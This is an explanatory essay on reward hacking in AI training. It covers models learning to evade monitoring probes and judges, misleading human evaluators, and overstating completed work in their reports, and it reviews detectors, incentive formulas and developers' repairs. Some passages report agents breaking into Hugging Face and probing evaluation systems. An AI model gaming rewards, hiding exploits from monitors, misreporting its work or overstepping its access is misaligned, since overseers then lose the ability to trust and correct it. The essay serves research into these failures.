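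These monitors offered little protection. Most runs still ended in hacking, and the models learned much less about programming than one trained without the loophole. The monitors also came to flag the models less often. The accuracy of the main judge, Qwen3 235B, fell by 43 per cent in the first three runs against it. On the same runs, the accuracy of three other judges not used in the training fell by 30 to 34 per cent. A second chlamydia test could find what the first had missed because it relied on different DNA, but a second judge may have many of the same weaknesses as the first. The researchers note that stronger judges or better instructions might reduce this effect.

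To find out how much the pattern of a monitor's mistakes matters, they also built artificial monitors by taking the correct verdicts and reversing a random share of them. Artificial monitors with 70 and 90 per cent accuracy did at least as well as realistic ones of the same or higher accuracy, both at suppressing hacking and at preserving the model's ability to program. Training can't exploit random mistakes, because an answer that gets past the monitor once is no more likely to do so the next time, whereas a realistic monitor may miss the same kind of answer every time.

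A judge's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would work. Qwen3 235B and another judge, GLM 5.1, classified about 86 and 85 per cent of a set of coding answers correctly. Yet the model trained against Qwen3 235B solved only 12.7 per cent of its test problems honestly, while the one trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4 per cent. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training, but the researchers tried only four. When they let two judges reason before giving a verdict, one improved and the other got worse.

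### When does hacking pay?

Some of these results follow from simple incentives. In the coding environment, the model earns 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 points for writing code that runs. An answer that successfully overwrites the tests always earns both. If the monitor catches a share c of such answers and the penalty is 3 points, the expected reward for hacking is

3.5 − 3c.

An honest attempt always earns the 0.5 points but passes the tests only some of the time. If it succeeds with probability s, and the monitor wrongly flags a share f of honest attempts, the expected reward for trying is

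0.5 + 3s − 3f.

When hacking began to spread, the model could solve about 35 per cent of the problems. Under a monitor with 90 per cent accuracy, c is 0.9 and f is 0.1, so hacking earns 0.8 points and an honest attempt earns about 1.25, even though most honest attempts fail.

Setting the two rewards equal gives the catch rate at which hacking starts to pay:

c = 1 − s + f = 1 − 0.35 + 0.1 = 0.75.

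If the monitor catches less than 75 per cent of the hacks, hacking earns the model more reward on average than trying to do the task. This assumes a constant false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. If false alarms become more common as the monitor gets worse, so that the false-alarm rate always equals the share of hacks missed, the threshold rises to 82.5 per cent.

These thresholds are hard for a real monitor to meet. On answers collected before the monitored training began, Qwen3 235B caught 67 per cent of hacks and wrongly flagged 3.5 per cent of other answers. Its threshold would be about 68.5 per cent, so hacking may already have earned slightly more reward than honest work. The probe caught only 51 per cent of hacks and would have needed to catch about 75 per cent. The monitors' initial gaps were large enough to explain why hacking spread, even without adaptation.

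That fits what happened in the runs with the probe. The first hacks to spread were ones the probe already missed, and it lost further accuracy only once hacking was common. If this order is typical, developers would have a chance to notice a problem before adaptation makes it harder to see. But they would need another way to recognise the early hacks, since the probe misses them.

The artificial monitor with 70 per cent accuracy also falls below the threshold. Under it, hacking would earn 1.4 points and an honest attempt only 0.65. Its success relative to the realistic monitors therefore mostly shows how badly those monitors did.

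According to the formula, easier problems should also reduce hacking, because the model gains more by trying to solve them. With 10 per cent false alarms, the monitor has to catch 90 per cent of hacks if the model can solve a fifth of the problems, but only about 60 per cent if it can solve half. In the experiments, models trained on easier problems did hack less often, with or without a monitor. Without one, all ten runs on the hardest set ended in hacking, compared with six out of ten on the easiest, where hacking also began about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the training on the easy problems made little difference, so the model wasn't merely slower to learn the exploit.

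Incentives alone can't explain the runs without a monitor, because in those runs a successful hack always earns more than an honest attempt. The model probably had more honest successes to reinforce before it found the exploit. This is consistent with Prime Intellect's experiments and with OpenAI's finding that its agents misbehaved most on tasks that might be impossible.

### Why not simply raise the penalty?

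If the penalty is P points instead of 3, the threshold becomes

c = 3(1 − s)/P + f.

Doubling the penalty to 6 points lowers the threshold from 75 to 42.5 per cent, which even the probe would meet. Halving it to 1.5 raises the threshold to 140 per cent, so hacking would score higher than honest work even if a monitor caught every hack. This matches part of what Wong and colleagues observed, namely that light penalties did nothing to prevent hacking and stronger ones suppressed it more effectively.

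But a strong penalty also gives the model more to gain from not being flagged. OpenAI found in 2025 that penalising visible intent could lead a model to hide it. In the probe runs, the more the monitor's penalty dominated the reward, the more the models tended to change in ways that reduced flagging, though the correlation was modest. With a double penalty that rose in proportion to the probe's score, 40 per cent of runs collapsed, and the model stopped producing useful answers.

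One run shows that a model can adapt to the probe without ever hacking. Wong and colleagues made the probe so sensitive that at first it flagged about 60 per cent of the model's answers, all of them false alarms because the model never learned the exploit. By the end of training, the probe flagged almost nothing. Avoiding false alarms is a reasonable thing for a model to learn, but the probe's catch rate on a collection of known hacks had also fallen from 89 to 48 per cent. If the model had discovered the exploit later, the probe would have been much less likely to catch it.

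A gentler approach is to discard flagged answers without penalising them. The model then learns nothing from those answers, so training doesn't directly reward evading the monitor. With the probe, this completely prevented the model from adapting, though hacks that the probe had missed from the start still got through. With the judge, discarding answers brought no benefit.

More surprisingly, hacking still emerged in four of the ten runs when the researchers used a perfect monitor to discard every answer they counted as a hack. An answer counted as a hack only if it passed the tests the model had written and failed the real ones. If the model overwrote the tests but also solved the problem, the answer stayed in the training data and earned its reward. The model could therefore keep learning to overwrite tests, and it was then a small change to overwrite them without solving the problem.

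### Monitors that worked better

The study's more hopeful results came from combining several changes. The researchers lowered a monitor's alarm threshold, replaced some of the hardest training problems with easier ones, and used a more capable judge. When they used probes, they discarded flagged answers instead of penalising them. They then tested the new designs in the medical and biography environments.

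In the medical environment, each question ended with a suggestion from the patient, and half of these were wrong. The model earned one point for agreeing with a doctor's answer and half a point for agreeing with the patient when the patient was wrong. It could have earned more by being right, but it still learned to flatter patients. The original probe had no effect on the flattery. The improved probe reduced the rate of flattery by 22.4 percentage points, to about the level in a model trained without the loophole, and lowered medical performance by only 1.2 points. The improved judge did equally well without lowering performance.

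The reward for biographies combined accuracy, the number of checkable facts, and the overall quality of the writing. The researchers created the loophole by counting the number of facts twice, and the model responded by inventing facts.

| Training | Accuracy of claims | Score for detail |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| No loophole | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Loophole, no monitor | 0.11 | 0.96 |
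| Loophole, original judge | 0.09 | 0.93 |
| Loophole, improved judge | 0.32 | 0.40 |

The improved judge eliminated this form of hacking, cutting its rate by 86.2 percentage points, whereas the original judge had not reduced it at all. But the model's claims were still much less accurate than they would have been without the loophole. An improved probe reduced hacking by only nine points. No method in the study's experiments fully prevented hacking without some loss of performance, and the study recommends that developers still design their training environments carefully.

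The improved monitors also raised many false alarms. In preliminary tests, the one used in the medical environment wrongly flagged 48 per cent of the answers that weren't hacks. No school system could treat half its honest teachers as suspects, but a developer can throw away the flagged answers and generate more. Optimists rarely mention this advantage over institutions. Replacing the answers takes more computing time, and the model may miss the chance to learn from some good ones.

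The researchers got even better results when they knew which exploit to look for. They trained a probe on examples of test-overwriting from three earlier runs, and it suppressed hacking both in repeats of those runs and in seven new ones. This supports the optimist's claim that developers can fix an exploit once they have seen it. In the new runs, however, the models still changed so that the probe flagged them less.

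How far these results apply to frontier models is uncertain. The researchers planted or chose every loophole and could label the hacks exactly, which real developers usually can't. They studied only one four-billion-parameter model, which answered without writing out its reasoning first. A larger model might learn to avoid a monitor in more sophisticated ways. The judges were also at least 59 times as large as the model. A company training a frontier model has no judge with anything like that advantage, although it can put far more work into its monitors than the researchers did.

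### Choosing the model that looks best

Even if no model adapts to a monitor, developers can produce a similar result by choosing between models. For example, one model might cheat on 4 per cent of its tasks, and a monitor might catch 90 per cent of that cheating. Another might cheat on 10 per cent, but in ways the monitor catches only 20 per cent of the time. The monitor would flag the first model on 3.6 per cent of tasks and the second on 2 per cent. A developer who relied on the monitor would release the second, which cheats two and a half times as often.

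This doesn't mean that choosing the model with the fewest flags is usually a mistake. The rate at which a monitor flags a model, F, is the rate at which the model cheats, T, multiplied by the share of cheating that the monitor catches, C. Suppose that T and C vary independently from one candidate model to another, and that their logarithms follow bell curves with variances V(T) and V(C). If a developer compares candidates by the logarithm of F, then on average the share of the apparent improvement that is real is

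V(T) ÷ (V(T) + V(C)).

If the candidates differ equally in how much they cheat and in how visibly they do it, half of the improvement is real. A model with a quarter of the typical flag rate would on average cheat half as much as a typical model, and the monitor would catch half as large a share of its cheating. The developer has chosen well but overestimates the improvement. If the candidates cheat at similar rates and differ mainly in how visible their cheating is, almost none of the improvement is real. Comparing more candidates produces a winner that cheats less and whose cheating is harder to detect.

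The formula assumes that how much a model cheats is unrelated to how visibly it cheats. If the models that cheat most also tend to hide it best, the developer's choice could make matters worse, as in the two-model example. If the models that cheat most are bad at hiding it, choosing by the monitor would be safer than the formula suggests.

OpenAI's sycophantic update shows how this can happen. Even if the company had never trained the model on users' ratings, it could still have ended up with a sycophantic model by using those ratings to decide what to release.

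Wong and colleagues avoided this trap because they knew which answers were hacks. They could see that a judge had become less accurate, or that a run with no alarms had produced a weaker monitor. A developer who doesn't know which answers are hacks can choose a model with one check and then measure it with another, as the Halland researchers did when they ran a second test on their samples. If the second result is much worse, the developer learns that it chose the model partly because the first check missed its exploits. For a model that leaves awkward findings out of its summaries, the second check would need someone who had read the documents.

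## Can evaluators recognise an exploit when the work is hard to check?

A reviewer has to read the whole document to check a summary for omissions. An altered test file is much easier to catch, because the reviewer can see the changed lines without judging the program's quality.

Research plans, policy analyses and long summaries are often hard to check, meaning that a competent evaluator cannot easily tell good work from work that only looks good. The further a task's difficulty exceeds what she can check in the time she has, the less likely she is to notice an exploit. An exploit that emerges early leaves more time for checking, but the extra time helps only if someone uses it to check more thoroughly.

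Suppose an evaluator approves a share *a* of correct answers and a share *b* of wrong ones. Her approval then multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by *a*/*b*. If she approves 80 per cent of correct answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones, the odds are eight times as high after she approves. If training makes the wrong answers more convincing, *b* rises towards *a*, and the developer learns less from her approval. She also approves more answers than before, so the model appears to be improving.

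### An experiment in persuasion

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tried to measure this effect with real evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They used two small language models and two tasks for which they already had reliable answers.

The first task was to choose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for it. The researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The second task was to write a program. Ten students with experience of the programming language had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked, and could run their own tests.

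During training, a reward model scored the arguments. The researchers tried one built for this task and another built from general human preferences. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. After training, the evaluators approved more of the models' work, but the work was hardly more accurate than before.

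| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5 per cent is worse than tossing a coin. The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they hadn't stopped trying. If they approved 80 per cent of correct programs both before and after the model's training, their approval would have multiplied the odds that a program worked by 2.7 before training and only 1.7 afterwards.

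Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, they were more consistent, and the evidence the model invented was more convincing. The trained model's programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and some faulty programs passed those tests. One of these programs passed only 26.8 per cent of the full test set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent, but its mistake was much easier to find.

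The researchers could detect this because they had held-out checks. Each programming problem came with 34 tests on average, and groups of three to five people with no time limit had settled the answers to the reading questions. A developer with only the quick evaluations would have seen approval rise and might have released the model.

### What the critics found

The experiment had serious flaws, however. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* and found that the training program cut each passage from an average of about 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads, to 482. When they asked GPT-4o whether the shortened training passages still contained enough information to answer the questions, it judged that 88.6 per cent did not. The reward model saw none of the passage. A model trained this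 way can hardly learn to answer correctly, though it can learn to sound convincing.

Chandna and colleagues then repaired one of the three set-ups, the reading task with the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both the language model and the reward model, replaced the language model with a newer one, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose above 70 per cent during training, whereas it had fallen slightly in the original set-up.

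The critics also tried the newer model and prompts with the shortened passages. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell, so the missing text can't fully explain the original decline. They concluded that reward hacking had disappeared, meaning that reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. But a model that earned more reward while its accuracy stayed near chance would also be raising its score without doing the task. The critics didn't run a new study with human evaluators, which would be needed to show whether such a model had become more persuasive.

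In their reply, published with the critique, Wen and colleagues said that common training software often truncates text, and that they had hidden the passage from the reward model to represent people who don't have time to check a long article. The first point doesn't help their case much, because a developer who noticed that most questions were unanswerable would fix the problem. The second is more relevant, since people often approve a summary without reading the original. But the 2024 paper presented its method as standard practice and didn't mention these restrictions, so the critics are right that it overstated what it showed.

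The programming result is less affected. The training program cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the model's answers, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues didn't test this, but they would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect.

The two studies suggest that a model is more likely to learn to persuade when the evaluator lacks the information to reward accuracy. Another experiment by Wen and colleagues supports this. When they rewarded a model for being correct, its accuracy improved, and its remaining mistakes fooled people far less often.

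### How good are the newer detectors?

Since 2024, researchers have built detectors that are very good at detecting some exploits. In *HackTrace*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor on 133,009 attempts by a small Qwen model to solve programming problems. The monitor uses both the model's internal activity and features of the finished files. Given a cheating attempt and an honest attempt at the same problem, it rates the cheating one as more suspicious 99.7 per cent of the time on average (an AUC of 0.997), compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

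But where the model could edit its tests, 98.2 per cent of the attempts that the researchers labelled as cheating involved editing them, so the result mostly shows how well a monitor recognises an altered test file. A monitor's performance also depends on which examples its developers label as cheating. On problems with editable tests, monitors trained only on successful cheating were poor at recognising cheating attempts in general, scoring between 0.133 and 0.650. Those at the lower end rated honest work as more suspicious than cheating.

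*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined eleven public datasets to cover a wider range of exploits. Six language models with no special training judged about 5,000 examples. The best had an AUC of 0.962 and classified 93 per cent of the examples correctly. The weakest wrongly flagged 35 per cent of honest examples. For the four stronger models that were run on every test, accuracy varied with the type of exploit.

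| Type of exploit | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with the reward | Replacing a checking function with one that always passes | 98–100% |
| Gaming the style | Filling a recommendation letter with superlatives | 91–95% |
| Deception | Reading the answer to a word puzzle from a file, then inventing plausible guesses | 90–92% |
| Gaming the evaluation | Storing the expected answers | 79–92% |
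| Exploiting the environment | Changing a time limit instead of fixing slow code | 54–72% |

The last row is uncertain because it includes at most 43 examples. The same four models were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on two datasets in which agents used tools over many steps, and the share of exploits they caught fell by about 25 to 28 points. Quan and colleagues warn that these datasets differ from the rest in several ways, so the length of the logs may not be the cause. The results are still discouraging because companies increasingly use AI for multi-step work with tools.

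False alarms are a bigger problem when work is hard to check. Suppose a monitor catches 90 per cent of exploits and wrongly flags 3.5 per cent of honest work, roughly the best detector's rates. If 100 tasks in 10,000 contain an exploit, the monitor will flag 90 of those and about 347 honest ones. A reviewer who needs two minutes to compare each pair of test files could check all 437 flags in about 15 hours. If each flag concerns an analysis that takes four hours to check, the reviewer will need about 1,750 hours, roughly a year's work.

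A benchmark like this also can't measure how often detectors miss exploits that nobody has recognised, because it scores detectors against existing labels. If an exploit has been mislabelled as honest, a detector that flags it is marked wrong.

A monitor that checks a model's internal activity can also miss exploits, even though it never reads the model's persuasive arguments. Wen and colleagues tested a method that had been almost perfect at detecting flawed code from a model deliberately trained by researchers to write it. The method did little better than guessing on their own model, which had learned to write misleading programs without being trained on such examples.

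Later work has been more successful with models trained on examples of cheating. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, trained three small models on data with different proportions of reward hacking. Their monitor's average score rose with the proportion, and its verdicts agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's assessments of the finished answers. But because the study treated GPT-4o's assessments as correct, it couldn't show whether the monitor detected exploits that GPT-4o missed.

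### Why one group's exploits were harder to catch

A monitor can miss more exploits even if no model has become better at hiding them. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20b "character training", which teaches a model to follow a written set of principles. One of these was never to game an evaluation. They then trained both the original model and the character-trained versions in coding environments that rewarded cheating, and all of them learned to cheat.

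The researchers measured this with programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions. An honest solution couldn't pass, so any program that passed must have cheated. They gave the logs to three monitors of different strengths, each set so that it flagged 2 per cent of honest work. On one set of tasks, with the models' reasoning hidden, the weakest monitor, Claude Haiku 4.5, caught 86 per cent of hacks by the original model but only 61 per cent of hacks by the character-trained models. The two stronger monitors caught most of the hacks by both the original and the character-trained models.

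Khursheed and colleagues think the character-trained models tended to cheat on tasks where cheating was harder to spot. They tested this on a second set of tasks, where all three monitors caught fewer of the character-trained models' hacks. When they looked only at the 70 tasks on which every model had cheated, the monitors caught about the same share of hacks from each group, so the difference on the second set came mostly from which tasks the models cheated on. This probably also explains the gap between 61 and 86 per cent, although the researchers report the check only for the second set.

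Suppose a monitor catches 95 per cent of hacks on easy-to-check tasks and 40 per cent on harder ones. If 84 per cent of one model's hacks are on the easier tasks, the monitor catches about 86 per cent of its hacks overall. If only 38 per cent of another model's hacks are on the easier tasks, the monitor catches about 61 per cent, even if neither model hides anything.

### Asking the model whether it cheated

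If outsiders struggle to recognise an exploit, a developer could ask the model. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tried this with the models it had caught cheating in its hacking tests. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the models didn't reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Even when they mentioned the action, they often said the rules allowed it. AISI thinks some of them may have misunderstood.

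Reading the models' reasoning wasn't enough either. The models often cheated without discussing it. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, decides how much reasoning to write and rarely wrote any before the relevant action. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

These tests were relatively easy to check. AISI wrote the rules, knew the intended solution and had a full record of the models' actions, so it could catch cheating by combining an automated monitor with manual review. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, its published results contain no undetected cheating, but it couldn't know about cheating that both the monitor and the reviewers missed.

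If a model doesn't reliably report whether it broke an explicit rule, its account of whether it did a careful literature review deserves even less trust. Its answer may depend on the question, though, since asking about suspicious actions requires the model to judge its own behaviour, while asking whether it read all 40 papers has a factual answer.

### One researcher's experience with harder work

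Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, got better answers from such direct questions. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), he writes that Claude Opus 4.5 often reported that it had finished a large project when it had skipped parts of it. When he asked whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically answered immediately that it hadn't.

However, Greenblatt had to suspect something first. In one case, he asked the model to reproduce a research paper's results and run further tests. It often left out substantial parts without saying so in its report. It tended to skip the harder parts, particularly those that a program couldn't easily check, and then produce a long list of what it had done. Greenblatt felt that models were improving faster at making work look good than at doing it. He would think a project was going well, then realise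 later that much less had been achieved than he had thought.

This is one researcher's experience, mainly with Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and his use is unusual because he often leaves agents to work alone for long periods on tasks close to the limit of their abilities. He expects people who do ordinary programming and supervise the model closely to see fewer of these problems. He also says it's often unclear whether a model is cutting corners or isn't capable enough.

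Greenblatt suspects the main cause is poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during training. Jeffrey Ladish, director of the non-profit Palisade Research, gives a similar explanation in an interview quoted by NDTV: "We reward them on the basis of what looks good to us".

Many people disagree with Greenblatt's overall judgement. He acknowledges that AI company employees in particular often believe current models try to do what people ask. He also thought Anthropic's reports described Opus 4.5 and 4.6 as much better behaved than he found them. Some people told him that OpenAI's Codex oversells its work less, though it is less competent on loosely defined tasks. These accounts could all be accurate if the companies mostly see easier work. But an employee who sees few problems on hard-to-check tasks may be missing them, as Greenblatt did at first.

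Greenblatt gave a chance of about 70 per cent that, within a year, the behaviour would be greatly reduced or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to using the models, and about 45 per cent that it would be virtually eliminated. These forecasts are for tasks as difficult for future models as his were for the models he used. But he thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking an answer is almost as hard as producing it.

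The year isn't over, and later evidence bears on these forecasts only indirectly. Claude Opus 5.5's low rate of cheating on CheatBench fits the hopeful forecast. AISI found cheating in models newer than those Greenblatt had used. But CheatBench and AISI both measured rule-breaking that a reviewer can find in a log, not weak analysis that sounds thorough. The forecast about the hardest tasks will be difficult to test, because fewer complaints about those tasks next year could mean either that models oversell their work less or that they do it more convincingly.

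### Better ways to check

AI-assisted review can sometimes make a hard-to-check task easier to check. If a second model reads a 300-page document and reports that the summary leaves out a failed trial on page 212, a person only has to look at that page. Greenblatt found that AI reviewers gave a reasonable picture of relatively straightforward work when he told them not to trust the original model's description of it.

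Evaluators were less reliable on harder work. Agents that commissioned reviews of their own work sometimes gave instructions that led to softer criticism. Misleading reports also fooled reviewers, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told them exactly what type of cheating to look for. Reviewers missed much more without that guidance. Agents that cheated could also get better reviews than agents that had achieved more, because the cheating agents overstated their results.

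A developer can avoid the first problem by choosing the reviewer and writing its instructions. It can also use a stronger reviewer, which helped in some of Khursheed and colleagues' tests. The method is still better at finding problems than at ruling them out. A person can verify the missing trial on page 212 but has no specific page to check if the reviewer finds nothing.

A held-out check gives stronger evidence if the developer can afford it. If experts with no time limit review n randomly chosen pieces of a model's work and find no exploits, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about

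3 ÷ n.

After 100 reviews, the exploit could still be in 3 per cent of the work. To get that figure below 0.1 per cent, the experts would need 3,000 reviews. If each takes a day, that is about 13 years of work for one person. The estimate also assumes that the experts recognise every exploit, which is doubtful on questions they disagree about.

Developers can make checking easier by setting tasks with a known answer. They could ask a model to prove a statement they know is false, or to summarise a document where they have planted an awkward finding. Khursheed and colleagues' contradictory tests use this approach. AISI once created a similar test by accident when it misconfigured a hacking task, making it impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert.

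Developers can use tasks like these to measure how often a model cheats or leaves something out in situations they have thought of, and how often their ordinary evaluators notice. Like CheatBench, these tasks can't reveal a type of flaw that nobody thought to plant.

Sometimes the developer can judge a model's work by waiting for the outcome. If a model predicts next week's electricity demand, the developer can compare the forecast with actual demand without following the model's reasoning. Road tests had the same advantage over inspecting Volkswagen's software. But many outcomes take years and depend partly on luck. Suppose a retailer uses two models to choose sites for new shops. One analyses the sites carefully, and 70 per cent of its choices succeed. The other skips the careful analysis but writes equally persuasive reports, and 60 per cent of its choices succeed. The retailer would need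 about 180 shops from each model before the difference reached two standard errors. If it opened 20 a year on each model's advice, that would take nine years, and it would probably have replaced both models by then.

Rewarding models for long-term results could also create new exploits. Greenblatt worries that a model trained this way might learn to tamper with whatever people later use to judge its work.

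Developers could also train models to admit when they take shortcuts. This is an attractive idea for hard-to-check work, because the model's own account could point evaluators to a problem they would never have found. The difficulty is in rewarding honesty when the developer can't tell whether the account is true. Suppose an exploit earns a reward R if nobody notices it, a confession earns nothing, and the developer catches a share c of the exploits that the model conceals and imposes a penalty P. Confessing then pays only if

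P > R(1 − c) ÷ c.

The penalty must be larger than the reward if the developer catches half of the concealed exploits, and more than 19 times the reward if it catches 5 per cent. The developer could instead let a model keep the reward when it confesses. The model would then have no reason to hide the exploit, but the exploit would still earn the reward.

Developers could also reward honest accounts on tasks where they know the truth, and hope that the habit carries over to tasks where they don't. Khursheed and colleagues' results are a reason for caution. While training their models in the coding environments, they also rewarded the models for following their principles in conversation, including when answering questions about not gaming a metric. The models cheated on the coding tasks just as much.

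## Do developers have the time, the incentive and the means to repair what they find?

A developer can recognise an exploit and still release a model that uses it. OpenAI's goblins, for example, carried over to its next model because its training had begun before staff found the cause. The optimistic argument works only if companies want to repair exploits, have time to do it, and know a repair that lasts.

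### What a company gains from a repair

An exploit usually makes a product worse. If a model writes programs that pass their tests but fail in use, customers complain or switch to a rival. Exploits also obstruct further training, because a model that already earns full reward by cheating gets no extra reward for learning the task. This happened with Wong and colleagues' models, which overwrote tests.

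Companies will go to considerable lengths to prevent AI exploits, at least after a public embarrassment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, the company extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which its stronger models use tools. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. It also says that tighter security was very expensive and greatly delayed its research.

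But the commercial incentive covers only the harm that customers notice. Suppose an exploit costs customers H a year, they notice a share v of that harm, and the company loses a pound of business for every pound they notice. If a repair costs C, the company profits from it only when

vH > C,

whereas customers would want the repair whenever H > C. Take two exploits that each cost customers £10 million and would each take £1 million to repair. One produces broken programs, and customers notice 80 per cent of the harm. The other leaves awkward findings out of summaries, and they notice 5 per cent. Repairing the first saves the company £8 million of business, but repairing the second saves only £500,000, so the company loses money on it.

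Companies' advertising suggests what they expect customers to notice. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises lower prices, cleaner code, and slides and documents that "read less like AI". Customers can judge most of this themselves. But the company also advertises its results on a test of legal work, which checks whether a model finds the relevant facts across a set of source documents. Few customers could check that, so a good benchmark can give companies a reason to compete on qualities that buyers would otherwise miss.

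Sometimes developers even have an incentive not to repair an exploit. Users rated OpenAI's sycophantic update highly, and the company had a commercial reason to fix it only once enough of them objected. When the harm falls on people who aren't customers, governments can penalize the company, but only if someone has noticed the exploit. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that Alabama opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach.

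### Closing a loophole or removing the habit

The researchers whose model learned to replace run_tests() could have stopped it by moving the real function where the model couldn't override it. This fix would have been quick and easy and would have closed that loophole completely, though the model might still have looked for another.

A general repair would make the model less likely to exploit any loophole it finds. Suppose a model works in settings that contain 200 loopholes and exploits half of them. A developer who closes 150 removes three-quarters of the exploits. If customers then use the model in new settings with another 300 loopholes, it will have 350 available, more than it started with. If the developer had instead trained the model to exploit only one loophole in 20, exploits would have fallen by 90 per cent in the old settings, and the model would have exploited the same small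 share of loopholes in the new ones.

The general repair is even more valuable if learning one exploit makes a model behave worse elsewhere. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) found that models that learned exploits in real training environments also misbehaved in other situations. Ordinary safety training helped mainly on tests that resembled a chat, so a developer that tested the models only in chat might have thought it had repaired them.

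Changing how the training framed the exploit reduced the spread. If the instructions present an exploit as acceptable, a model can learn to use it without learning to break rules. A developer could in principle do this before finding the exploit, so the method is attractive against hidden ones. But it doesn't close the loophole, and its effect on the exploit itself is hard to predict. Prime Intellect's permissive instruction, for instance, had opposite effects on its two models.

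OpenAI had good reason to attempt a general repair after the Hugging Face incident. Axios reports that OpenAI's investigation found agents in one training run had increasingly learned to probe and exploit parts of their environment. OpenAI says it made changes at many stages for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, from the mix of pretraining data to how the model's work was graded in reinforcement learning.

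OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports encouraging results. The company took the hardest tasks from the hacking evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56 per cent of tests. Astra never did, and it still solved some of the tasks honestly. In another test, Astra never tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had just blocked one of its actions.

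The first test closely resembled an incident the company already knew about, and Astra did worse on other tests. It cheated on 47 per cent of CheatBench. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, AISI found that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. These attacks reach a target through software or services the target relies on. Astra is a much better hacker than Sol, so it may have succeeded where Sol would have failed. Even so, these results suggest that OpenAI's repair worked best in situations like the one that prompted it.

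### Repairs that take two days

Developers may soon be able to make general repairs much faster. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to repair ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. The study came from Anthropic and its fellowship programme.

For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the result, and the agent repeated the process for up to 48 hours. The agents weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, and the scoring program disqualified any method that clearly damaged the small model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

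The researchers wanted to avoid repairs that worked on only one test, so they scored each model on three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, they calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the training had closed:

closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score).

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, which falls sharply if any one share is low. For example, if a method closes 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and 1 per cent on a third, the ordinary average is about 60 per cent, but the geometric mean is only about 20 per cent. This mattered because improvements didn't carry over to other benchmarks when the agents optimised for just one.

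Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers chose for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas and because the best of about 150 noisy scores is partly luck. But each agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for each human, so a developer could afford to run many agents.

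If these results hold for larger models, the repair time for a familiar failure could fall to a few days. A developer that finds sycophancy two weeks before release would then have time to fix it. But someone must already have built several good measures of the failure. If a model had an exploit that nobody had recognised, the agents would have no measure of it to work with. Chen and colleagues originally called their study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title replaces "reliably" with "well-characterized", which is more accurate.

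Failures that appear only during long tasks would also take longer to repair. An agent that trains a model for 30 minutes per attempt can make at most 96 attempts in 48 hours. If each attempt requires a three-day test, the agent can make only ten in a month.

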